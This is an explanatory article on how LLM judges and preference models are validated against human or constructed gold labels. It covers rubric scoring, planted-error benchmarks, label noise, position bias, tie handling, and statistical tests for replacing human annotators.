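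The LLM judges rarely recognized ties, but this explains only a small part of the gap between people and evaluators. When Fan and colleagues removed ties, GPT-4o's score rose to 66.3% and Auto-J's to 70.0%. The models' scores with and without ties imply that ties make up about 4% to 11% of the English pairs.

Excluding ties, choosing the longer English answer is right about 43% of the time. Choosing the shorter one would therefore be right about 57% of the time, close to the 60.0% of DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model. But in the expert labels of Xu and colleagues, the longer answer was usually better. Counting only relevant information seems to have removed the advantage of length in English, though the longer answer still won 57% of the Chinese pairs.

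LFQA-E covers less than its size suggests. Its model-written answers come from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, because Fan and colleagues expected answers from stronger models to be harder, and therefore more expensive, for annotators to tell apart. The evaluators also received the reference and instructions to judge only by it. LFQA-E therefore tests whether an evaluator can judge two answers against a reference, which people who use an LLM judge on new questions often don't have.

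### From a preference to a checklist

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, so two very different answers can both score well. HealthBench has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. The score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

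Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for sending the patient to an emergency room and 3 for plain language, and subtracts 5 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that meets all three criteria earns 5 of 10 possible points. An answer that only sends the patient to the emergency room, and does so in dense jargon, earns 7, so it would be labeled the better answer if labels were based on these scores.

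Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, turned rubric scores into gold labels for research reports. One pair of reports addresses how best to improve small language models. Developers can use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good results, or distillation, which trains it on the output of a larger model. The rubric comes from an earlier benchmark, ResearcherBench, which scores a report as

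coverage = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

These are the nine criteria, in shortened form, with the verdicts on each report:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that RL greatly improves small models | 2 | No | Yes |
| Why distillation works better than RL for small models | 3 | Yes | No |
| Training in several stages | 2 | No | No |
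| How RL lets small models reason for longer | 2 | No | No |
| How limited capacity hinders RL in small models | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Why transferring a larger model's reasoning beats learning it by RL | 2 | Yes | No |
| Industry cases in which distillation did better | 2 | No | No |
| How model size affects the choice of method | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| How distillation avoids the cost and instability of RL | 1 | Yes | No |
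| Weight of criteria met | 18 in all | 10 | 6 |

Report A scores 10/18, or 0.56, and report B scores 6/18, or 0.33, so A is the gold choice. Readers can trace this label to the criteria and see how much it depends on who wrote them. Three criteria, worth 6 of the 18 points, ask for reasons to favor distillation. Report A met all three, while report B, which gave a balanced comparison, met none. Without those criteria, A would score 4/12 and B would score 6/12, making B the gold choice.

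The rubric also has no criterion for sources. Report B cited 32 different sources, including recent papers, while Report A had 21 references and repeatedly cited one older model and a blog.

Three LLM judges working without the rubric all preferred B, which Liu and colleagues count as an error. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts on 20 hard cases and found that in 63.5% of them the judge had relied on qualities outside the rubric. Such a verdict may come from a poor judge or from one that valued something the rubric omits. Other verdicts involved clear mistakes. For example, two judges dismissed a film's real box-office figure as invented because they read the Chinese unit *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion.

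### Who writes the criteria

LLMs helped make these labels. For ResearcherBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted possible points from discussions and papers, experts checked them, and graduate students turned them into weighted criteria. OpenAI's o3-mini then decided which criteria each report met. Liu and colleagues also used reports from DeepResearch Bench, where an LLM writes the criteria and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the reports.

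Three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for one ranked the reports for each task. Their agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues discarded cases without a consensus and cases where the human verdict completely contradicted the LLM's. The second exclusion removes some of the cases in which the rubric or the LLM was most likely to be wrong.

Liu and colleagues respond to the concern about circular labels by noting that they tested neither of the two main scoring models. But the three evaluators with the best scores on pairs all have some connection to the labels. GPT-4.1 (91.9%) had scored some of the reports at an early stage. Kimi K2 (87.5%) belongs to the same family as a model that helped filter the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9%) belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This pattern does not prove an unfair advantage, since Alibaba's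 Qwen3 was less than a point behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4.1 found the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write the questions and criteria in *ResearchRubrics* without LLMs, because people who only review a machine's draft may lean toward what is already in it. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final adjustments. The 101 questions have 2,593 criteria in total, with weights from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark requirements, smaller positive ones mark desirable extras, and negative ones penalize likely mistakes. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who were familiar with the topic, not specialists in each question.

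This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. Automation is much faster. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark with 9,430 criteria, which its makers extracted automatically and then revised by hand. They spent more than 400 hours on expert review, or roughly two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions with about 7.5 criteria each. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of these criteria come from survey papers and others from a language model's own knowledge.

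A rubric can penalize only the mistakes its writers foresaw, so adding writers or hours would still leave gaps. A report that meets every criterion keeps its full score even if it makes a false claim that nobody expected. Checking every claim the rubric doesn't cover would be slow, and *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says accuracy is difficult to validate reliably in assessments of this kind. People can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as HealthBench's physicians often did.

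Giving an LLM judge a rubric's criteria does not specify how to weigh them. *JudgeProfile* gave judges six qualities as a rubric and compared the results with those obtained by learning weights for the same qualities from the gold labels. Results with learned weights matched the labels better for three of the four judges and about equally well for the fourth.

### Making an answer worse on purpose

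A researcher who deliberately makes one answer worse can label it as the worse one without a rater. The label stays correct even if annotators overlook the error, as some did in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling*.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used this idea in LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs. In each pair, one answer does what the user asked and the other does not. Zeng and colleagues adapted 100 pairs from existing collections and built the other 319 so that the wrong answer would often look better.

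For the largest group of these pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction, such as one asking why the sky is blue, and found a similar one that asked for something different, such as why sunsets are red. A weak model answered the original instruction. A stronger model or a person answered the other one, so the competing answer was likely to be well written but about the wrong thing. Four evaluators based on ChatGPT then judged each pair in both orders. The researchers dropped a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, then checked the rest by hand and corrected or removed any without a clearly better answer.

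Team members who had not built the pairs judged a sample of 80, two people to a pair, and agreed on 94%. GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the adapted pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Its score on the misleading pairs rose to 82.8% when it received general rules for judging, wrote criteria for the instruction and drafted its own answer first. These scores are three years old, and they overstate how often the same evaluators would fail in ordinary use because the filter kept pairs that had fooled similar programs.

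Three preference models scored 31% to 38% on the misleading pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. One of them, SteamSHP, was trained partly on Reddit votes and scored 31.1%. Something about the wrong answers made these models favor them, since merely missing the errors would have produced scores near chance.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses errors that a model made unprompted instead of planted ones. GPT-4o answered difficult questions in mathematics, programming, reasoning and college subjects, all with solutions that a program can check. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and, when some were right and others wrong, paired a right one with a wrong one. A second model rechecked the responses so that correct solutions with unusual formatting would not be marked wrong. The researchers therefore knew in advance which answer in each pair was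 better, and because GPT-4o wrote both, their style gave fewer clues.

Each judge saw the 350 pairs in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a mistake. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept its choice after the swap would score about 50%, but one that guessed again after the swap would score about 25%, because it would have to be right both times.

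The best model in the original study, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. In *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, scores reached 93.5% on a held-out quarter of the JudgeBench pairs in its collection.

### What a known error proves

If an evaluator prefers the worse answer in a well-made pair, the choice can't be attributed to taste, but a correct choice is harder to interpret. In JudgeBench, judges were about as good at recognizing correct solutions as at solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and, with a better prompt, judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. A judge can work out the solution and pick the response that matches it, but an open question about history or health has no single solution to match.

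The model that writes the answers can also change which judge scores higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 7.7 points on pairs that GPT-4o wrote, but on a second set, which Claude wrote, it fell to 44.8% and trailed GPT-4o by 9.1 points. Models seem to have particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes.

Differences in style also affect an evaluator's score. Suppose an evaluator notices the error in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks the more polished answer. In ordinary pairs, where the better answer is the more polished one 70% of the time, it is right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of cases. If both answers are equally polished, it has to guess whenever it misses the error, and it is right in 80%. If the worse answer is always more polished, it is right in only 60%. The evaluator's ability to find errors is the same in all three cases. The 60% score measures that ability most directly,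 but only the 88% score shows how often the evaluator would be right on ordinary pairs.

Style can also reveal the label. *JudgeProfile* found that clear differences in style made the labels of RM-Bench, a test for preference models, highly predictable, so an evaluator could score well without finding the errors.

Tan and colleagues argue that when two answers both follow the instructions, a correct one should beat an incorrect one, and style should matter only if both are correct. This rule suits mathematics problems but is hard to apply to a long explanation, which may contain one minor error among many useful points. Under it, a thorough account of a war with one wrong date would rank below two accurate sentences. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that LLMBar has a similar limit, since it tests only whether an answer follows instructions and could better reflect the variety of real requests.

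### The loudspeaker answers again

Physics experts were divided over the two answers about how a loudspeaker vibrates. Raters given a reference that described waves combining would probably favor the answer with the ocean waves, but they could favor the other if the reference rejected the question's premise. Although the raters would have a clear rule to follow, the choice of reference would largely decide the result.

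A rubric could give points both for correct physics and for a comparison that a beginner can follow. The experts would then have to agree on how much each should count instead of which answer is better. They might still disagree, but anyone using the label could see which weights produced it and try others.

This pair has no planted-error label, because nobody deliberately added an error to either answer. A researcher could create one by inserting into the ocean-wave answer the claim that the louder wave erases the quieter one. This would test whether an evaluator can catch that mistake, but not whether it can judge if the analogy was worth using.

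Results in *JudgeProfile* suggest that these are different abilities. Judges that did very well on JudgeBench agreed with only 59% to 66% of the labels in Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The judges may value different things from the voters, but some of the gap may come from votes that other people would have cast differently.

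## What an agreement score measures when the labels are imperfect

An agreement score counts every mismatch as the evaluator's mistake. When the gold label for a pair of answers is wrong, an evaluator loses a point for picking the better answer and gains one for picking the worse. How much this distorts the score depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the evaluator tends to be wrong about the same pairs.

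### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better. An evaluator picks it with probability p, the gold label picks it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. The two match if both pick the better answer or both pick the worse one:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Evaluator is right on | Agreement if all labels are right | Agreement if 90% are right | Agreement if 75% are right |
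|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top row gives the noise ceiling. When 75% of the labels are right, a perfect evaluator scores only 75%. Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between evaluators, because each point of real accuracy adds only 2q − 1 points of agreement, where q is the share of labels that are right. At q = 0.75, an evaluator that is ten points more accurate than another scores only five points higher.

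Anyone who knew q could undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

An evaluator with 68% agreement would be right on 86% of pairs if q, the share of correct labels, were 0.75, but on 80% if q were 0.80 and 95% if q were 0.70. Researchers rarely know q that precisely, so a small error in q can cause a large error in the evaluator's corrected accuracy.

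### Mistakes that the evaluator and the labels share

The formula fails if the evaluator has learned the same bias that made the labels wrong. Suppose 25 of 100 pairs are labeled wrong because the worse answer was more popular. Evaluator A is right on 90 pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to popularity. Evaluator B has learned to favor the kind of answer that becomes popular, and is right on only 65.

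| | Right on the 75 pairs with correct labels | Right on the 25 pairs with wrong labels | Right in total | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A (on average) | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 | 67.5 + 2.5 = 70 |
| Evaluator B | 60 | 5 | 65 | 60 + 20 = 80 |

Evaluator B scores ten points higher although it is right far less often. Its 80% also exceeds the noise ceiling of 75%, the score a perfect evaluator would get, because B repeats some of the labels' mistakes. If B's mistakes had been independent of the labels' mistakes, it would have scored 57.5%, so shared mistakes account for 22.5 of its 80 points.

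An evaluator can become like B by learning traits that popular answers share, such as jokes or greater length. Testing on more pairs from the same forum would not expose the problem, because the new labels would have the same bias. Testing both evaluators on pairs where the better answer is known for another reason, such as an error planted in the other answer, could show that A is better.

Independence is especially doubtful when an LLM helped to make the gold labels. The nine LLM judges that Kohli tested often made the same mistakes, and not mainly because some items are hard for every judge. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have had, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely by difficulty.

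### The order of the two answers

A program that always picks the first answer benefits if the gold label falls there more often than not, and so does a judge that has some skill. Suppose a judge recognizes the better answer in half of the pairs and picks the first answer in the rest:

| Share of pairs with the gold answer first | Always picks first | Recognizes half, otherwise picks first |
|---|---|---|
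| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% |

Balancing means putting the gold answer first in exactly half of the pairs, and random ordering does about the same in a large set. A habit of picking the first answer then gives the judge no advantage. The habit still causes mistakes, but they no longer depend on how the researcher arranged the data.

Swapping goes further because the judge evaluates each pair in both orders, which reveals contradictory verdicts. The judge in the table would give the same verdict twice on half of the pairs and contradict itself on the other half. Its score would be 50% if the researcher counted contradictions as failures, 75% if the researcher gave them half credit, and 100% if the researcher dropped them.

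Zheng and colleagues tested early LLM judges by swapping the order of the two answers. GPT-4 favored whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 favored the first in 75% and never favored the second. Part of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favored the second answer more often than the first.

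Verdicts were least consistent on open questions. They stayed the same after the swap in 86% of mathematics and coding cases, but in only 44% of science cases, 42% of writing cases and 36% of humanities cases. The bias nearly disappeared when the answers differed widely in quality. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

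Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. Position bias also doesn't always favor the first answer, since the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the second.

### Human agreement as a standard of comparison

Even good evaluators can't reach 100% agreement, so researchers often compare an evaluator's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. If WebGPT's workers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their 73% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

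Now suppose an evaluator is also right 84% of the time. It agrees with any one rater 73% of the time, just as another rater would. But many benchmarks use a majority label, and the majority of three such raters is right about 93% of the time. The evaluator's agreement with that majority is

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.07 ≈ 0.79

A report could then truthfully state that the evaluator agrees with people 79% of the time while people agree with each other only 73%. But the evaluator is no better than a single rater, and it scores higher only because it was compared with a more accurate standard. With five raters its score would rise to 82%, and with an unlimited number to 84%. A fair comparison would set aside one rater and measure how often that rater and the evaluator each match the majority of the others.

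The estimate of 84% is unreliable because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on an easy half of the pairs and 55% of the time on a hard half, or 75% overall. They will agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. Applying the simple model to that 70.5% would give an estimated accuracy of 82% for each rater. Shared bias among the raters would inflate the estimate further.

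### GPT-4 and the experts on MT-Bench

The best-known claim of this kind comes from MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, "even higher than the agreement among humans (81%)". The experts were 58 people, mostly graduate students. Each MT-Bench conversation has a first question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 judged the answers in two ways, by comparing them directly and by scoring each one separately. These are the results:

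| | First question, ties included | First question, ties dropped | Follow-up, ties included | Follow-up, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (direct comparison) and an expert | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (separate scores) and an expert | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

Both figures measure agreement with one expert at a time, so majority labels do not explain GPT-4's lead. A judge can still agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by picking the most common opinion. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters.

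They also calculated that a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual experts 90% of the time. The figure follows if each pair of answers has two votes. The judge can match both experts in the 81% of cases where they agree, but only one in the other 19%, so its highest possible score is 0.81 + 0.19/2, or about 90%.

Under the simple model, agreement of 81% and 85% would mean that each expert is right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94% of the time. The data are too weak to support this conclusion. The human figure comes from 479 votes and GPT-4's from 859. Even if all these votes were independent, the four-point lead would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points. The votes share 80 questions and 58 voters, so the real margin is probably wider.

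GPT-4's lead also depends on whether ties are counted. With ties included, it is three points ahead on the first question and one point behind on the follow-up. These figures are consistent with GPT-4 agreeing with experts about as often as another expert did. They can't show whether GPT-4 judged the answers well or shared the experts' tastes, and simple predictors using only surface features of the answers could reproduce two thirds of MT-Bench's votes.

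### What happens to ties

The treatment of ties can determine whether GPT-4's separate scores agree with experts more or less often than experts agree with each other. On the first question, the scores agree with experts 60% of the time when ties are included, compared with 63% between experts. When ties are excluded, the figures are 85% and 81%. Excluding ties also raises chance agreement from 33%, with three possible verdicts, to 50%, with two.

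Dropping ties can hide a judge's position bias. Claude-v1's verdicts usually changed when the answers swapped places, yet without ties it matched the experts on 85% of the first-question votes, as often as GPT-4 did. With ties included, Claude-v1's agreement fell to 54% and GPT-4's to 66%. Contradictory verdicts counted as ties, so dropping ties removed the cases that position bias had decided, leaving 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons and 64% of GPT-4's. Agreement without ties is therefore little evidence of a judge's quality unless the researcher also reports how many pairs remain.

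Including ties has a drawback too. An expert who votes for a tie thinks the answers are about equally good, while a judge's "tie" may mean that it picked whichever answer came first in both orders. If these two kinds of tie coincide, the score counts the judge's position bias as agreement. The voting page for MT-Bench also asked people to use the tie button sparingly, so the number of human ties partly reflects that instruction.

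### Leaving out contested pairs

Some benchmarks keep only the items on which raters agree, which makes the labels more trustworthy and raises every evaluator's score. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Five people rated each dialogue turn written by a language model, and the researchers grouped the turns by how many raters gave the most common score. All five raters agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

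| Raters who gave the most common score | Agreement of a judge using a five-point scale | Agreement of a judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The first judge would look almost twice as good if a researcher reported only the last row instead of only the first. The items are single turns of everyday dialogue, but raters probably disagree at least as much about long answers.

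Subasic and colleagues interpret human disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult, but noisy labels alone could produce part of the pattern. If three raters and an evaluator are each right 84% of the time on every pair, no pair is harder than another. When the raters are unanimous, their label is right more than 99% of the time, and the evaluator agrees with it on 83% of pairs. When they split two to one, the majority label is right only 84% of the time, and agreement falls to 73%, even though the evaluator is just as accurate on these pairs.

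### When two evaluators judge the same pairs

A lead of a few points may be luck, and the usual margin of error for a single score is the wrong tool for checking. When two evaluators judge the same pairs, those on which both match the gold label, or neither does, have no effect on the gap. Only the remaining pairs count. If the first evaluator alone matches the label on b pairs and the second alone on c pairs, out of n in total, then

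gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that the first evaluator matches 210 of 300 labels and the second matches 198, a gap of four points. The margin of error (1.96 standard errors) depends on how often the two evaluators differ:

| | Only the first matches | Only the second matches | Gap and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar evaluators | 16 | 4 | 4 ± 2.9 points |
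| Less similar evaluators | 36 | 24 | 4 ± 5.0 points |
| Evaluators tested on separate sets of 300 pairs | – | – | 4 ± 7.5 points |

The same four points are good evidence of a difference in the first case and weak evidence in the other two. If a paper reports only the two scores, readers can't tell which case applies.

Label noise makes real differences between evaluators harder to detect. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the gap between two evaluators' agreement scores shrinks by half, and the researcher needs roughly four times as many pairs to detect it. Pairs that share a question are also not fully independent. MT-Bench compares six models on each question, which gives 15 possible pairs, and one strange question can affect all 15. Repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, instead of single pairs, gives a more accurate margin of error.

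### Judging answers and ranking systems

A judge's mistakes on single pairs can cancel out when it ranks whole systems, as many did in Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports. A judge with higher agreement can therefore produce a worse ranking. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from systems A and B and makes 30 mistakes, 15 in favor of each system. It agrees with the correct labels 70% of the time but gives A the right number of wins. Another judge makes ten mistakes on the same pairs, all in favor of A. It agrees with the labels 90% of the time but overestimates A's win rate by ten percentage points.

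On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges gave the six models win rates close to those from human votes, even though GPT-4 matched only about two thirds of individual votes when ties were included. But GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, differences that could matter for a leaderboard. GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, and the researchers had too little data to decide whether the other two judges really favored their own answers.

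As with the research reports, agreement on single pairs was higher when the systems differed more in quality. GPT-4's judgments matched people's about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger.

### Statistical tests for replacing annotators

Researchers need more than an agreement score to decide whether an LLM can replace a human rater, because no particular score marks where replacement becomes acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the LLM directly with each rater. The test requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

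The procedure sets aside one person at a time. For every item, it checks whether the LLM or that person matches more of the other people's labels. If they tie, both get credit. A statistical test then checks whether the LLM's share of successes is higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of LLM labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the LLM passes overall if it succeeds in this test against at least half of the people.

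Suppose an LLM does better than an expert on 15 of 100 items, the expert does better on 20, and they do equally well on 65. Counting ties for both, the LLM's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. With an ε of 0.2, the LLM beats the expert before the correction (p is about 0.007), even though the expert did better more often. With an ε of 0.1, it doesn't. An LLM can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it isn't as good as a person.

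Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where all six failed against every expert. GPT-4o matched the majority label there 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, so GPT-4o would have come out ahead in a simple comparison of agreement. It may not have been worse than the experts despite failing, because each expert had judged only about 82 items, most items had just two judgments, and disagreement among people makes the test hard to pass.

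The test is also limited by its assumption that the raters' collective opinion is a good substitute for the truth. Calderon and colleagues show in a theorem that, for choices between categories, the ideal judge by the test's standard always gives the majority's label. A judge that reproduced every popular misconception in the labels would therefore get a perfect score, and one that corrected them would lose points.

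A further requirement is that the same people label many of the same items, which rarely happens on sites like Chatbot Arena. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label. After repeating this many times, it compares the chance-corrected agreement of the mixed panels with that of the human panels. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for instance, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56. The LLM passes if the mixed panels' agreement stays above this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

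Eighteen LLMs, some released in 2026, passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. All the LLMs passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none on a set about persuasion.

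One of the datasets, a collection of small images, has known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a picture is a much clearer task than choosing between two explanations.

The test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend human agreement of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell short of that, but MultiPref, whose raters compared written answers, reached 0.28.

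An LLM can also pass with a mixed group of raters while disagreeing with some of them. Four LLMs passed on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, but only one passed separately for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Omar and colleagues also concede that their test cannot detect mistakes that the LLM shares with people. In a simulation with one such shared bias, fewer than 5% of the inferior models passed, but the result could differ with a stronger bias or a different kind of bias.

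### Pairs with more than one reasonable label

So far we have assumed that one label is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when several are reasonable. Raters usually have to choose one option, even if they would accept another. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters instead for every option they consider reasonable, which is called a response set.

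The two methods can favor different judges. In an invented set of 100 pairs, one answer is clearly better in 60, and either choice is reasonable in the other 40. People who have to choose in those 40 pick the longer answer. Judge X is right on all 60 clear pairs and picks the shorter answer in the other 40. Judge Y is right on 45 of the clear pairs and picks the longer answer in the other 40.

| | Matches the forced choice | Makes a reasonable choice |
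|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 | 100 |
| Judge Y | 85 | 85 |

Forced choices make Y look much better than X, although Y made 15 real mistakes and X made none. The evaluator with popularity bias gained in a similar way, except that here the labels aren't wrong and only omit that another choice was acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge they selected with the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected with their own approach. Rating toxicity is a different task from comparing long answers, but the same problem arises when answers differ mainly in length or level of detail.

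Converting existing forced choices into response sets requires knowing how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, which can vary from pair to pair. Guerdan and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose among acceptable options in the same way. Collecting response sets directly avoids some of this guesswork, but raters who accept both answers too readily would make bad judges look good.

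### Using a few expert labels well

A cheaper approach is to let an LLM judge label everything and use a small number of expert labels to correct the result. Suppose the judge compares two systems on 10,000 questions and gives system A 60% of the wins. Experts label 400 of these pairs. On those 400, the judge gives A 61% of the wins and the experts 54%. The judge seems to favor A by seven points, so A's corrected win rate on all 10,000 questions is 53%.

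The number of expert labels saved depends on how often the judge agrees with the experts. If both choose A about half the time and judge labels cost nothing, a standard form of this correction multiplies the number of expert labels needed by 1 − (2a − 1)², where a is the agreement rate. At 80% agreement, 64 expert labels give an estimate as precise as 100 would without the correction, and at 90%, 36 are enough.

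Kohli reports that Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a limit to these savings in 2025: if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the need for true labels by more than half. Researchers most need cheap evaluation for the newest models, but a more capable judge is also hardest to find for those models. The result also assumes the labels are true. If the experts share a bias, the correction will move the judge's estimate toward that bias.

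Another way to save expert time is to choose which items experts label. Lail (2026) points out in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that a judge may be uncertain either because it doesn't know what experts would think or because it correctly expects them to be divided. More labels help only in the first case, so choosing the items on which the judge is least certain can spend expert time on items where more labels won't help.

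Lail's method has the judge predict how human labels will divide, then counts the prediction as a certain number of real labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of people will choose the first option, 20% the second and 10% the third. If this prediction is worth five labels, it adds 3.5, 1 and 0.5 labels to the three options. If five people then split 1, 3 and 1, the totals become 4.5, 4 and 1.5, so the new estimate is 45%, 40% and 15%. Another label helps most on items whose estimates rest on little evidence.

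Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences that had 100 human labels each, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. To measure the noise in the human labels, he split each set into two groups of 50, whose distributions differed by an average of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 2. Lail uses this figure as the noise ceiling, although a perfect prediction should miss by only about 0.11, because just one side of the comparison would contain sampling error. The judge's predictions missed by about three times 0.158, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

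With the same number of expert labels, sending experts the items least familiar to the judge removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty. But the much simpler rule of sending the items with the fewest existing labels did almost as well. Lail attributes the small difference to the data, because all the sentence pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the judge. No public dataset has both items that vary widely in familiarity and enough human labels on each item to test the method properly.

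## Two claims of matching or beating GPT-4, recalculated

A small evaluator that judges long answers as well as a large LLM would be useful because it costs far less to run. Two papers report such results. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, by Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research, presents a preference model with only 220 million parameters that agreed with human gold labels on 66.8% of pairs, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. In the other paper, the linear model by Jahan and colleagues nearly tied with GPT-4o, at 68.3% to GPT-4o's 69.4%.

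Both papers publish enough detail to recalculate parts of these results. The lead over GPT-4 depends on how GPT-4's ties count, and the near-tie with GPT-4o depends on labels that come mostly from upvotes.

### Training on votes and constructed pairs

During training, the preference model saw a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the procedure adjusted the model unless the better one's score led by a required margin:

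loss = max(0, margin − (score of better answer − score of worse answer))

When upvotes decided which answer was better, the required margin between the two answers' scores was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes. That margin was 1 point for 100 upvotes against 10, but only 0.11 for 13 against 10.

Rosset and colleagues added pairs that they constructed to teach the model particular principles, which they call axioms:

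- Relevance: an answer to the question should beat an answer to a similar but different question.
- Groundedness: an answer that ChatGPT wrote with web passages in front of it should beat answers written without them.
- Truthfulness: an answer should beat a version whose claims ChatGPT has deliberately falsified.
- Relevant evidence: an answer based on relevant passages should beat one based on irrelevant passages.
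- Thoroughness: ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers should beat the other, less popular answers.

The relevance pairs used the same 905,000 Stack Exchange questions as the votes. The other kinds used between 35,000 and 69,000 questions each.

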